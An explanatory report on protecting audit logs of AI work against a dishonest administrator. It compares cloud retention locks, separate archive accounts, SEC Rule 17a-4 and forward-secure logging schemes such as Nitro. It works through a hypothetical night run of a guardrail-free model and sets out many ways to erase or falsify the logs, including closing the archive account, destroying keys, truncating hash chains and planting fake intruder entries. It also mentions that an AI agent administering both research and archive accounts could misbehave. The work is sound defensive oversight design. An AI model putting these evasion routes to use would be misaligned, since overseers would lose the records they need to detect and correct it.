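The lock on the example file expires on 1 January 2028. Expiry doesn't delete the file, but from then on an administrator with the right permission can, and a lifecycle rule can do it automatically. If a whistleblower first mentions the night run in March 2028, the log may already be gone, and its deletion would look like routine cleanup. Azure is unusual in that users can delete a file after its policy expires but still can't overwrite it.

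Customers can set a longer lock, up to 100 years on Amazon and Google, but they have to pay for the storage throughout and can't undo the lock. They can also extend locks before they expire. One solution that AWS describes lists the stored files every week and extends any lock whose remaining time is about to fall below a chosen minimum. However, an administrator can stop that process, and the existing locks then expire on the dates last set.

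A legal hold has no expiry date, but removing it ends its protection immediately. If the retention period has already passed, an administrator can remove the hold and delete the file within moments. A customer can limit who has the legal-hold permission, which helps against most employees but not against someone who can grant the permission to anybody.

On 8 September 2026, Amazon introduced a compromise called an event hold, described in AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026). An event hold keeps a file locked until somebody releases the hold, and then for a set period after that. A company could hold its logs until an audit is complete and then keep them for another year. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the period that follows the release.

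The duration matters if the person who releases the hold is dishonest. If the bucket had used event holds with a duration of 30 days, the figure AWS uses in an example about recovering from ransomware, the administrator could have released the hold on 11 January 2027 and deleted the log on 10 February. Under the fixed 365-day lock, the administrator could not have deleted it until January 2028. A company can get the benefits of both by setting a fixed minimum date alongside the hold, because S3 applies whichever date is later.

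AWS also suggests giving one identity permission to release holds and another permission to delete versions, so that removing a file takes two people and a waiting period. An administrator with full rights can act as both, so the only remaining protection is the waiting period, which helps only if someone notices the release in time. AWS says that CloudTrail logs all hold operations, and S3 can send a notification when somebody releases a hold.

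### Destroyed keys

Cloud storage encrypts files. A customer can let the provider manage the encryption keys, or manage its own through the provider's key service. If the company in the example manages its own key, the administrator may be able to delete it. Once the deletion takes effect, the log file is still in the bucket with its lock intact, but nobody can read it. AWS states that Object Lock does not protect against this.

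Google Cloud says its key service won't destroy a key version that encrypts files in a locked bucket until those files' retention periods have ended. On Amazon, a company can instead leave the key with Amazon or give control of it to someone who doesn't administer the logs. The second arrangement works only if the log administrator cannot take over that person's login or account.

Destroying an encryption key to hide a log is conspicuous. The auditor can still see that the file exists and when it arrived, and CloudTrail records the key's deletion. One key may also protect months of logs, so destroying it would make many unrelated files unreadable too. But if the administrator only wants to keep anyone from learning what the run involved, an unreadable log works as well as a deleted one, and the administrator can plausibly blame a mistake in key management.

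### Whose clock decides

All of these retention periods depend on comparing a stored date with the current time. S3 makes that comparison on Amazon's machines, whose clocks a customer's administrator cannot control.

A company that runs write-once software on its own servers loses this separation. If the software trusts the server's clock, an administrator who moves the clock a year ahead makes every 365-day lock expire at once. A wrong clock also gives new files the wrong expiry date, because a default retention period counts from the recorded creation time. The system therefore needs a time source that its administrators can't set, and it should reject sudden jumps and report them to someone other than those administrators. Even a trustworthy clock gives limited protection if the same administrator can replace the software that reads it or remove the disks.

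Write-once optical disks, the older technology, don't have this dependence. Nobody can rewrite the burned surface on any date, although somebody can still destroy a disk or swap it for another. US financial regulators had such disks in mind when they wrote the rule that the cloud locks later had to satisfy.

### Rule 17a-4(f) and the audit-trail alternative

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve records of their business. In 1997, the SEC adopted paragraph (f), which let them keep these records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

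The SEC later loosened its reading of what counted as a write-once format. Its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) recounts that in 2003 the commission accepted storage systems that prevent changes through a combination of hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. This was important for cloud storage, where software enforces the lock on ordinary disks.

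In 2017, a group of trade associations petitioned the SEC to drop the write-once requirement. They wanted a standard like that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets and asks firms for appropriate systems and controls without prescribing a result. The SEC refused to go that far, objecting that such a standard sets no specific outcome to test. In October 2022, it amended the rule to let firms use either write-once storage or an audit trail. Firms had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023.

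A firm that chooses the audit-trail alternative may let people change or delete records, provided that its system can re-create the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the trail to show every modification and deletion, the time of each action and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. The trail must also include any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to restore the original.

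The reasons were mostly practical. Firms told the SEC's staff that they ran their business on systems that changed constantly and copied records into write-once storage only to satisfy the rule. The locked copies were static snapshots and hard to search. LPL Financial, a broker-dealer, wrote that its write-once system was expensive to build and maintain and served no purpose beyond compliance. Examiners rarely asked for the locked copies, because they too found the business systems easier to use.

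The one exception was that examiners asked for the write-once copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record. That is the case in which a dishonest administrator matters, but a firm that relies entirely on an audit trail may no longer have a write-once copy to produce.

The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same level of protection as write-once storage. It seems to do so against an employee who edits a record through the firm's software, because the system logs the edit and keeps the earlier version. It is doubtful that it does so against someone who controls the whole system and has access to the trail and the old copies. The rule requires the trail to maintain security, but the SEC deliberately left the choice of technology to the firm. A careful firm could store the trail itself in compliance mode.

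The audit trail also starts too late for a security log. The SEC gives the example of the blotter, a broker-dealer's daily record of trades. A firm's system may update the underlying information all day, but the audit-trail requirement applies only to the finished record. A similar rule for the night run would allow changes to the log entries until the company declared the day's log complete.

Before 2022, a firm had to notify its examining authority before it used an electronic system, and supply a statement from itself, the vendor or another qualified party that the storage met the rule's conditions. The SEC abolished both duties and relaxed the requirement for a complete write-once backup. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a firm may now use other means of redundancy that are at least as good as a backup system. The rule still requires an executive or an outside party to promise regulators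 access to the records.

### What the Cohasset assessments cover

Cloud providers often support their claims about write-once storage by citing assessments from Cohasset Associates, a records-management consulting firm. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock*, Cohasset has assessed Object Lock against Rule 17a-4(f) and the corresponding rules of the CFTC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. AWS says an assessment also covers event holds.

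Microsoft hired Cohasset, a private firm, to evaluate Azure. According to Microsoft, Cohasset found that Azure's storage meets the relevant storage requirements when a customer uses it to keep files in a write-once state. Because the finding covers only what the product can do under certain settings, and comes from a firm the vendor hired, it does not replace a regulator's examination of a particular customer.

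The condition about settings is easy to overlook. Microsoft says that a policy must be locked before its storage complies with Rule 17a-4(f), so a customer who leaves the policy in the unlocked test stage doesn't comply, even though the product has been assessed. Microsoft also logs changes to policies on containers, including the user, the time and the new retention interval, but does not audit changes to policies on individual versions.

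An assessment of the storage also does not show whether the log files in it are complete or true. If the administrator in the example removes the bucket's default retention on 11 January, every file that arrives from 12 January onward may have no lock, but the company can still say that its logs are in a product that Cohasset has assessed.

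## Log archives in separate accounts

Compliance mode stops every user of an AWS account from deleting a locked file, but it doesn't prevent the account itself from being closed. If the company keeps its log bucket in the same account as its research machines, the people who run those machines also have power over the logs. The standard remedy is an archive account, a separate cloud account that is used only to store logs from the others and that ordinary administrators cannot enter.

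### One trail for the whole organization

The archive's logs come from an organization trail, which administrators of member accounts cannot switch off. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* explains that CloudTrail puts a copy of the trail in every member account and sends all the accounts' events to one bucket, with a folder for each account. Accounts that join later start logging automatically.

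Control Tower, an AWS service for setting up and governing many accounts, can create the archive as well. According to AWS's *Service integration accounts*, the archive account is now officially called the "CloudTrail administrator account", though many customers still call it the log archive account. AWS recommends giving access only to the teams responsible for compliance and investigations. In recent versions of Control Tower, the bucket accepts CloudTrail files only from accounts in the same organization, so an outsider cannot fill it with misleading logs.

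Google Cloud and Azure allow the same layout, with projects and subscriptions as the rough equivalents of AWS accounts. A company can route logs from all its Google Cloud projects to a bucket in a separate project, or export logs from many Azure subscriptions to storage in a dedicated subscription.

The person behind the night run may have full permissions in the research account where it took place, but none in any other account. In that case, on 11 January the person can delete the research account's own trail and stop colleagues from viewing its Event history. But the organization trail had already delivered its copy, at about 1:05 on the night of the run, to a bucket that the person cannot open. The archive therefore protects against this person about as well as a copy outside the company would, at least for the events that the trail covers. It will include the read of the weights only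 if somebody had switched on data events.

### Who can enter the archive

AWS's statement that logs in the Control Tower archive "cannot be changed" is fair for a member account's administrator, but not for the management account's. The same page says that the management account's root user and administrators have full access by default to everything Control Tower manages. AWS's *Delete Amazon S3 Buckets in the Log Archive Account* explains how to enter the archive with an organization-level login and delete its buckets. A company that wants to protect its logs from those administrators also has to lock them in compliance mode.

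Whoever controls the management account can also stop new entries from reaching the archive by changing the trail. The management account can share control of the trail with up to three other accounts, which AWS calls delegated administrators, and whoever controls one of those can change the trail too. The management account can also remove a member account from the organization. CloudTrail then deletes that account's copy of the organization trail and stops adding its events to the archive, where the earlier logs remain.

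A shared identity system is a less obvious weakness. Many companies use one system to issue logins for all their cloud accounts so they can remove a departing employee's access everywhere at once. An administrator of that system can reset an archive employee's password or create a new login with the same rights. Even if the archive account is configured correctly, it can't detect that someone else is using an employee's valid credentials.

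On Azure, a company's log archive can belong to the same tenant as its logins and other cloud resources. A tenant is the company's own section of Microsoft's identity service, Entra. Microsoft's *Protect tenants and subscriptions from abuse and fraud attacks* states that deleting a tenant also deletes all the resources in it. Microsoft requires the tenant to pass several checks first, but describes them as a way to reduce accidental deletion.

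### Closing an account that holds locked logs

If the archive is a member account, a full-rights administrator can close it from the management account without logging in to the archive. The archive's own root user can also close it. If Control Tower manages the account, the customer has to remove it from Control Tower's management first.

Closing the account takes between a few minutes and several hours. For the next 90 days, the company can read the logs only if it contacts AWS Support and gets the account reopened. It must pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. After the 90 days, AWS permanently closes the account and deletes its contents, including any files in compliance mode.

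If the administrator closes the archive account on 11 January 2027, the log of the night run becomes unreadable that day. AWS deletes it around 11 April, almost nine months before the lock was supposed to end on 1 January 2028.

AWS keeps a trail running after its account is closed, so that a customer who reopens the account has an unbroken record of its activity. This works if the trail's bucket is in another account that is still open. When the company closes the archive account, the trail has nowhere to deliver its files. CloudTrail retries a failed delivery for 30 days. If the company reopened the archive on day 60, it would probably recover the log of 1 January but find a gap of about a month after the closure.

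A company can write a policy that forbids closing particular accounts, which AWS presents as protection against accidental closure. The company has to attach the policy to identities in the management account, because service control policies do not apply to that account. Someone who controls the management account can remove the policy.

### Who would notice the closure

Closing an archive account is hard to hide from anyone who uses it, because searches fail, other accounts lose access, and the console labels the account as closed for up to 90 days. AWS also emails a confirmation to the root user's address, but this helps only if the email reaches somebody independent, and a full-rights administrator may control the company's mail system.

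CloudTrail records the closure, but AWS leaves it to customers to set up an alert. AWS publishes a design for one, which must run in the Northern Virginia region because AWS processes closure requests there. Elastic, a security software company, offers a ready-made detection rule. The rule's documentation, *AWS Account Closed*, tells investigators to contact the account's owner immediately because a closure "should never be a surprise". In the night case, the owner of record might be the administrator.

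An administrator's closure of the account can go undetected if no one checks before the records expire. Event history keeps the record of the closure for 90 days, and AWS also waits 90 days before it deletes the archive. AWS's *CloseAccount* explains that a final event then records the account's departure from the organization, but only in the management account's event history. If that entry also lasts 90 days, it expires in mid-July 2027, and an auditor who arrives in September would find neither the archive nor the two entries.

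That auditor would still know that the company once had an archive and now has none, and would have good reason to ask why. Closing the account destroys every log in it, including those of thousands of unrelated events, so the administrator cannot use it to make the night look uneventful. But the administrator could blame a reorganization or cost-cutting, and after April nobody could recover the file to check.

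Closing the management account as well would be far more disruptive. The company would first have to close or remove every member account, according to AWS's *Closing a management account in your organization*.

### Azure subscriptions and Google projects

Azure does not let a customer delete a subscription that contains a locked policy. Pravallika KV (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's help forum, told a customer to remove the policy first, but a locked policy cannot be removed, so the customer has to wait until the files expire.

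The owner can also cancel the subscription. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, storage then becomes read-only, and Microsoft waits 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting the data. It automatically deletes the subscription itself after 90 days. Microsoft warns that files under a write-once policy may prevent a customer from manually deleting all of a subscription's resources, but lists no exception for those files in the automatic deletion.

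A customer asked on Microsoft Q&A, the company's help forum, whether this meant that write-once protection did not cover the deletion of a subscription. The reply was that the data is "deleted subject to retention policy", with a link to a page about disabled subscriptions. The link suggests that "retention policy" means Microsoft's rules for former customers rather than the lock on the file. Microsoft also states that if a customer with an active lock stops paying, the ordinary retention terms of the contract apply. A company should therefore not assume that an Azure lock will outlast the subscription.

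When a customer locks a bucket's retention policy, Google Cloud automatically places a lien on the project that contains the bucket. Nobody can delete the project until someone removes the lien. A project owner has permission to remove it, so the lien prevents careless deletion but only adds a step for an owner who intends to delete the project.

Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes how to require a second person's approval to remove a lien. Nobody has permanent permission to remove liens. Someone who needs it must request it, and if a designated colleague approves, they receive it for a short time, such as an hour. This is an improvement on a single owner, but an administrator who can assign permissions across the organization can still restore the old permission or appoint a more agreeable approver. The two-person rule therefore holds only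 if no one person can change it.

### Three places for the archive

The archive could be in the company's own AWS organization, in a separate one, or at a different cloud provider. A separate organization needs its own owners, logins, billing and recovery contacts, because sharing any of these can give the company's administrator a way into the archive.

If the archive account's root email address is on the company's mail system, whoever runs that system can request a password reset and read the reply. AWS warns of a related problem when an account's root email address uses an internet domain registered through the same account. Closing the account suspends the domain, so email stops arriving. The customer then can't recover the account without email or restore the domain without the account.

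A provider can suspend a customer who stops paying. If the company pays the archive's bills, the administrator may be able to endanger the archive by letting them go unpaid. The archive's owners should have their own budget or pay in advance.

The table shows what happens on 11 January under each arrangement if the log is in compliance mode or its equivalent. It assumes that different people run the archive in the second and third cases, using logins issued outside the company's identity system.

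| Attempt | Same organization | Separate organization | Different provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log in as an archive employee | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Delete the locked file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Close the archive account | Works; the file is gone after 90 days | Fails | Fails |
| Stop sending new logs | Works | Works, but the archive's owners can see it | Works, but the archive's owners can see it |
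| Get a dishonest Amazon employee to destroy the file | Could work | Could work | The copy survives |

Moving the archive to a separate organization makes the biggest difference. The administrator can still stop or redirect the trail, because it belongs to the company's own organization. But if the archive's owners were watching for CloudTrail's hourly digests, they would notice when the digests stopped arriving and could ask why within a few hours. The log of 1 January would still be in their bucket.

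Keeping the copy with a different provider protects it from Amazon's mistakes and staff, but getting the log there is harder. CloudTrail delivers to Amazon's storage, so the company needs a program to copy each file across. An administrator who controls that program could make it skip a file or send an altered one. If the program also copies the signed digests, the archive's owners can detect when any file covered by a digest is missing or altered. The program should be able to add files at the second provider but not change or delete them.

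### Counting people and credentials

A company might archive the logs from its 40 cloud accounts in an account at a second provider. If the same three people administer all of these accounts through one identity system, and any of them can reset the others' logins, one person can control everything, including the archive. An archive at the same provider as the 40 accounts would offer better protection if it were run by people whom that person could not impersonate or overrule.

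One way to measure an archive's independence is to list every way to change, hide or destroy it, and find the smallest number of people needed for each. The list should include password resets, account recovery, account closure, billing and changes to the approval rules. The lowest number measures the archive's independence. Suppose that six people run an archive and any change to its settings takes three of them. If one of the six also has the root password and can close the account alone, the lowest number is one.

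An organization may have fewer independent administrators than its organization chart suggests, depending on who controls their credentials. Two administrators with separate security keys count as one if either can register a new key for the other. Programs count as administrators too. If an AI agent can administer both the research account and the archive, its mistakes or misbehavior can affect both, however many employees nominally supervise it.

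Authority is harder to count than credentials, because two employees with separate credentials may both report to a chief executive who could order them to close the archive. Having two employees still helps, because either could refuse or tell somebody. Forethought fears AI will erode this protection when leaders no longer need many willing helpers. A company mainly worried about its own leadership needs at least one person on the list whom the leadership cannot dismiss, which is the argument for giving a copy to an auditor or regulator.

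### Trusting the cloud provider

All these arrangements rely on a provider to enforce the lock. Amazon's systems can erase files in compliance mode, and they do so 90 days after an account is closed. The lock is a rule in software that Amazon's staff maintain, so an employee with enough access could in principle delete one customer's file or disable the check that protects it. Amazon also writes the CloudTrail entries, runs the clocks and signs the digests, so insiders who controlled all these systems could produce a false log with a valid signature.

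The provider's own staff seem unlikely to alter a customer's logs. A storage engineer at Amazon normally has no interest in what one customer did and wouldn't know which file mattered. Large providers restrict and record their employees' access, and outside auditors examine those controls. A provider caught altering one customer's logs would also alarm all its other customers. However, customers cannot inspect most of these safeguards themselves. Some providers let a customer approve staff access to its data, but this is little help against a dishonest administrator, who could be the person giving approval.

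An honest support employee may be a more realistic weakness. AWS Support will delete a closed account's remaining trails on request. Microsoft Support can help a customer remove a subscription, after which the customer has only seven days to reactivate it. Support staff can check whether the person asking is entitled to make the request, but an administrator with full rights would pass that check. If the archive belongs to a separate organization, support staff have grounds to refuse because the administrator does not own it.

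This trust is much weaker when the AI developer owns the cloud. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, all develop AI models and sell cloud services. If such a company keeps the logs of its own models on its own cloud, the people who maintain the storage locks, clocks and encryption keys are colleagues of the people whose actions are logged. A full-rights administrator normally has no power over the provider's staff, but here an executive may manage both groups.

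Teams inside a company as large as Google can still be well separated. A researcher there presumably cannot get the cloud storage team to delete a file, and that team has outside customers who depend on the same locks. These barriers protect against employees much better than against the chief executive. They may also be missing if the developer runs its models on internal systems that it doesn't sell, since no customer or outside assessor has a reason to examine those.

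Renting from another company does not always give full independence either. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each provider has a financial interest in the reputation of an AI developer that is also its customer. This is not evidence that either would tamper with a log, and both would risk much larger businesses by doing so. Still, a developer that wants its archive to convince skeptics would do better to choose a provider with no stake in the company and to let outsiders hold the logins.

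## Hash chains and signing keys that are erased after use

A locked file or a separate account protects a log only while whoever runs the storage enforces the rules. Hash chains and changing keys work on the entries themselves, so a reader can check the log wherever it is stored. They can't stop anyone from deleting the log. They are meant to make a falsified log fail a check, but whether it does depends on what the falsifier knows.

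### Time-stamps that depend on their neighbors

The idea of linking records by their hashes came from work on certifying when a document was written, for example to settle which of two inventors had an idea first (Haber and Stornetta, 1991, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*). A late insertion in a bound paper notebook with numbered pages and no blanks leaves traces, but a change to a digital file does not. A time-stamping service could sign the document's hash together with the date, but a dishonest service could sign any date.

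Their solution made each certificate depend on the one before it. The certificate for the nth request contains the request's number, the time, the client's identity and the document's hash, along with the previous request's details and a hash of the previous certificate's own linking data. The service then sends each client the identity of whoever made the next request.

To back-date a document to last Tuesday, the service would have to find two inputs with the same hash, because clients already hold Tuesday's certificates and each certificate contains data from the one before it. A suspicious reader can ask the next client for a certificate, then the client after that, and continue in either direction. Haber and Stornetta concede that one fraud remains possible, a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates".

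They also warn that a time-stamp shows only that a document existed by the stated time, not that it was new. This is enough to expose the backdated approval in the night case. If the approval first enters the chain at breakfast, it comes after the run in the sequence, whatever date is written on it.

The protection comes from the clients, who hold the certificates and have no reason to cooperate in a fraud. A company's log normally has one writer and one store, and the same administrator may control both.

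### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash computed from its own text and the hash before it:

h_j = H(h_{j−1} ‖ m_j)

Here m_j is the text of entry j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h_0 is a fixed string, such as a row of zeros. The table shows a chain for the night run, with invented four-character hashes. A real SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64 characters.

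| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 00:59, administrator logs in | 3f1a |
| 2 | 01:00, machine starts with guardrail-free model | b72c |
| 3 | 01:04, machine reads the weights | 90de |
| 4 | 04:00, machine stops | 5ac8 |

To check an entry, an auditor joins the previous entry's stored hash to the entry's text, hashes the combination and compares the new hash with the one stored in the entry. Suppose the administrator edits entry 2 to name an approved test model. Hashing 3f1a with the new text gives, say, e419 instead of b72c, so entry 2 fails. Entry 3 still passes because its check uses the stored b72c, which is unchanged.

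The administrator can repair entry 2 by replacing its stored hash with e419, but then entry 3 fails. Repairing entry 3 makes entry 4 fail, and once the administrator repairs entry 4, nothing fails.

| What the administrator has changed | Entries that fail | Last hash in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of entry 2 | 2 | 5ac8 |
| Text of entry 2 and hash 2 | 3 | 5ac8 |
| Text of entry 2 and hashes 2 and 3 | 4 | 5ac8 |
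| Text of entry 2 and hashes 2, 3 and 4 | None | A new value |
| Nothing, but entries 3 and 4 are gone | None | b72c |

(An auditor who recomputes the whole chain from entry 1, without relying on the stored hashes, would find mismatches at entries 2, 3 and 4 in the first case. Both methods detect the edit.)

The fourth row shows why a bare hash chain doesn't protect against somebody who controls the whole log. Recomputing the hashes requires no secret, and an ordinary laptop can do it for a million short entries in seconds. The only remaining evidence is that the last hash is no longer 5ac8, which helps an auditor who recorded 5ac8 beforehand somewhere the administrator couldn't reach.

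*BioFirewall* explains why truncation, the last row, passes: every prefix of a valid chain (its first so many entries) is itself a valid chain. The software wrote entries 1 and 2 before entries 3 and 4 existed, so the first two can't contain any trace of the later ones, and checking the shortened log can't reveal the loss.

BioFirewall's own log has this weakness. The paper states that detecting a rewrite by a privileged party requires publishing the latest hash externally. The released software has a connection for an outside store but does not operate one. The paper's threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot write to the audit log, so it excludes dishonest administrators.

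Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, has published its latest hash in the *New York Times*. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of the printed hash.

### Keys that change after every entry

Repairing the chain is harder if each entry also has a message authentication code, because the administrator in the example then needs a secret key to produce new codes for entries 2, 3 and 4. But the logging software needs the key too, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it there and can then sign a false version of everything the machine ever logged.

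In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, now usually called forward security, as the property that someone who steals today's key cannot use it to forge earlier entries. To achieve this, the logging system repeatedly computes a new key from the old one, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, turned this into a complete logging scheme. An untrusted machine writes the log, and a trusted machine elsewhere checks it later. At the start, the two share a secret, A_0. For entry j, the untrusted machine takes these steps:

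1. It derives an encryption key from A_j and the entry's type, and encrypts the entry's data.
2. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, encrypted data, entry type).
3. It computes an authentication code, Z_j = F(A_j, Y_j), and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j.

The fourth step works because anyone with A_4 can hash it to get A_5, but nobody knows a practical way to get A_4 back from A_5.

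Suppose an outside intruder takes over the logging machine just after it has written entry 4 and moved on to A_5. The intruder can edit entry 2 and recompute the hashes Y_2, Y_3 and Y_4, but can't compute the matching codes, because they require A_2, A_3 and A_4, which the machine has erased. The trusted machine still has A_0 and can compute every later key from it, so it will reject whatever codes the intruder makes up. The intruder can't read the earlier entries either, because their encryption keys came from the same erased secrets.

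This arrangement also lets an auditor read some entries without being able to change any. The trusted machine can release the encryption key for one entry while keeping the authentication key. For example, an auditor might receive the keys to login entries but not to entries that record employees' questions to a model.

An intruder can truncate an unfinished log without leaving an invalid code. Each code is stored openly beside its entry, so a log cut off after entry 2 still ends with a valid one. The intruder can't extend the shortened log, because a new entry 3 would need A_3. Schneier and Kelsey end a completed log with a closing entry, after which the machine erases the final key, so an intruder who arrives later can't fake a closing entry at an earlier point. While a log is still open, the trusted machine needs another source for how many entries the log should contain.

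The trusted machine is also a weakness, since anyone who has A_0 can forge the entire log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how public-key cryptography can remove this weakness by separating creating a log from verifying it.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that none of this would be necessary if the logging machine always had a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it could send each entry away as it wrote it. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank only now and then. Cloud machines are almost always connected, so for a company with a trustworthy archive, erased keys mainly protect entries during the seconds or minutes before they leave the machine.

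### An administrator who controlled the keys from the start

Erasing keys protects entries written before an intruder gains control. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written afterwards, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. An administrator with full rights has control from the start. They may have created the machine, installed the logging software and set the starting secret, A_0, and could have kept a copy of it. Nobody could detect this from the log, because a code computed with a copied key is identical to one computed with the original.

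Giving A_0 to an outside auditor keeps the administrator from getting the secret out of the trusted machine, but the logging machine also needs the secret, and the administrator controls that machine. The auditor cannot confirm from the log that the software erases its old keys, because a modified version that saved each key before replacing it would produce the same entries. Even unmodified software can leave a key behind if a routine backup copies the machine's memory before the software erases the key.

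The protection therefore depends largely on when the administrator decides to cheat. Suppose the run on 1 January was an impulse, nobody had saved any keys, and only the auditor has a copy of A_0. If the administrator tries to rewrite the log on 11 January, full rights don't help, because they can't restore an erased key. But an administrator who planned the run in December could have saved the key before starting, or replaced the logging software with a version that ignored the machine.

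Schneier and Kelsey's list of uses for their scheme includes a similar case, where a marginally trusted person controls the computer and may want to "rewrite history". The scheme works here only if something keeps that person away from the keys, such as a sealed chip that updates them internally and never releases them. An administrator might still be able to have the chip sign a false new entry, but the chip could not sign a false old one because it would have moved on to a later key.

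The same paper describes a subtler trick, in which an attacker who has taken over a machine without leaving an entry logs a fake attack hours after the real one. In the night case, the administrator could add entries at 4:30 that appear to show an outside hacker breaking in. Every code would be valid, and an investigator might spend weeks looking for the hacker.

### The moment before an entry is signed

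Even against outsiders, forward security protects an entry only once the machine has signed it. Secure logging programs for Linux, the operating system on most cloud machines, used to place events in a queue and sign them slightly later. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder who gained control quickly enough could alter events still in the queue. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan) reports that this attack broke every secure logging system except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella's team built in response.

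These systems record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. On the machine that ran the guardrail-free model, such a log could show a program opening the files that held the weights, even if the company had left CloudTrail's data events off.

KennyLoggings signs each event as soon as it occurs, inside the kernel (the core of the operating system), with a key it uses only once. It prepares these keys in advance to save time, so it keeps about 3.2 megabytes of secrets in memory. It also stores its authentication codes unencrypted. Zhao and colleagues point out that an intruder can therefore delete the latest entries and restore the code stored for the last remaining entry, and the shortened log will still pass verification.

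QuickLog2, a 2022 system by Hoang and colleagues, avoids this by keeping a single running code for all the entries and storing no earlier codes, so an intruder has no old code to put back. But one altered entry makes the whole batch fail, and the auditor can't tell which entry it was.

### Nitro

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues presented Nitro, which is designed to combine the strengths of its two predecessors. It doesn't need the custom kernel that both of them require, because it uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel without modifying it.

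For each entry M_i, Nitro updates a running authentication code, or tag:

T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ G(K_i, M_i)

G is a message authentication code, K_i is a fresh key, and ⊕ is XOR, an operation that combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string twice cancels it out. The key comes from a secret state, and Nitro replaces the key and the state as soon as it has signed the entry. The current tag stays in memory. Occasionally Nitro also saves a copy to storage, encrypted with a mask X_i that it computes from the secret state and uses once:

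C_i = T_i ⊕ X_i

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 4 and wants to pass off entries 1 and 2 as the whole log. The shortened log needs T_2 as its final tag. If KennyLoggings had written the log, T_2 would be in storage. Nitro has stored at most C_2, which the intruder can't unmask without X_2, whose source is gone. The intruder can't work backwards from T_4 either, because removing the contributions of entries 3 and 4 would require K_3 and K_4, which Nitro has overwritten.

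The auditor has the starting state and can recompute every tag, masked or not. If the log has been altered, the auditor looks for the last stored copy that still matches. Every entry up to that point is genuine, a guarantee QuickLog2 doesn't provide. Zhao and colleagues prove that an attacker can cheat only by breaking the underlying authentication function or guessing a tag. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so each guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right.

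Nitro gives each core its own key, state and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. At 32 bytes of key and state per core, the secrets on a 36-core machine take up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings. Smaller secrets leave less for an intruder to find through side channels, such as tiny differences in how long the processor takes to fetch data from memory.

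The team compared Nitro with other systems in seven stress tests, running each test 30 times. The tests included simulating a mail server and compiling the Linux kernel.

| System | Tamper-evident? | Data lost across the seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

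The paper's range of 31% to 98% for existing systems therefore comes only from QuickLog2, which lost more than 90% in six tests and 31% in the kernel compilation. The team didn't test KennyLoggings because QuickLog2 had outperformed it in earlier work. eAudit, an ordinary logger without protection against tampering, lost little until the team added signing, which suggests that signing causes heavy losses unless designers plan the whole system around it. The tests ran the machines at full load, so losses on a normally loaded machine should be much lower.

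Nitro was also faster. QuickLog2 increased the tests' processor time by between 15.9% and 895.1%, so the worst case took almost ten times as much as it would have without logging. The paper reports that Nitro's advantage was 10 to 25 times in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times on more ordinary programs, such as Firefox. Nitro's own designers made all these measurements.

A variant, Nitro-R, discards repeated entries before signing them. In the stress tests, this removed 88% of the entries and reduced overhead by a further 24%. In the ordinary tests, it removed about half and reduced overhead by a further 11%. But in a log meant as evidence, discarding entries amounts to deliberate omission. If a program reads the same file many times within a second, the log may show only one read. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro for financial systems, government and critical infrastructure.

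Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, it also relies on the initial state staying secret, so an administrator who installed it and kept a copy of that state could falsify the log from its first entry.

### Separate audit devices

Unlike Nitro, HardLog (2022) and OmniLog (2023) each send entries to a small separate circuit board, whose storage the logging machine can't rewrite. An intruder who controls the main machine can send the board false new entries but can't alter the old ones or truncate the log.

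For a chosen set of critical system calls, HardLog makes the machine wait until the board has stored the log entry. The machine does not wait for other entries, which reach the board within 15 milliseconds. The OmniLog paper argues that this is too slow, because it found that even a simple attack could tamper with logs in about 5 milliseconds. OmniLog therefore protects the entry for every system call before it lets the call proceed.

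| System | What it stores | Result of cutting off the latest entries | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KennyLoggings | A tag for every entry, unencrypted | The shorter log can pass | 3.2 MB of secrets in memory |
| QuickLog2 | One running tag | The check fails, but doesn't locate the damage | Heavy losses under load |
| Nitro | A running tag, with occasional encrypted copies | The check fails and shows the last good copy | Entries can still be destroyed |
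| HardLog | Entries on a separate board | The intruder can't remove stored entries | Special hardware; a short delay for non-critical events |
| OmniLog | Entries on a separate board | The intruder can't remove stored entries | Special hardware |

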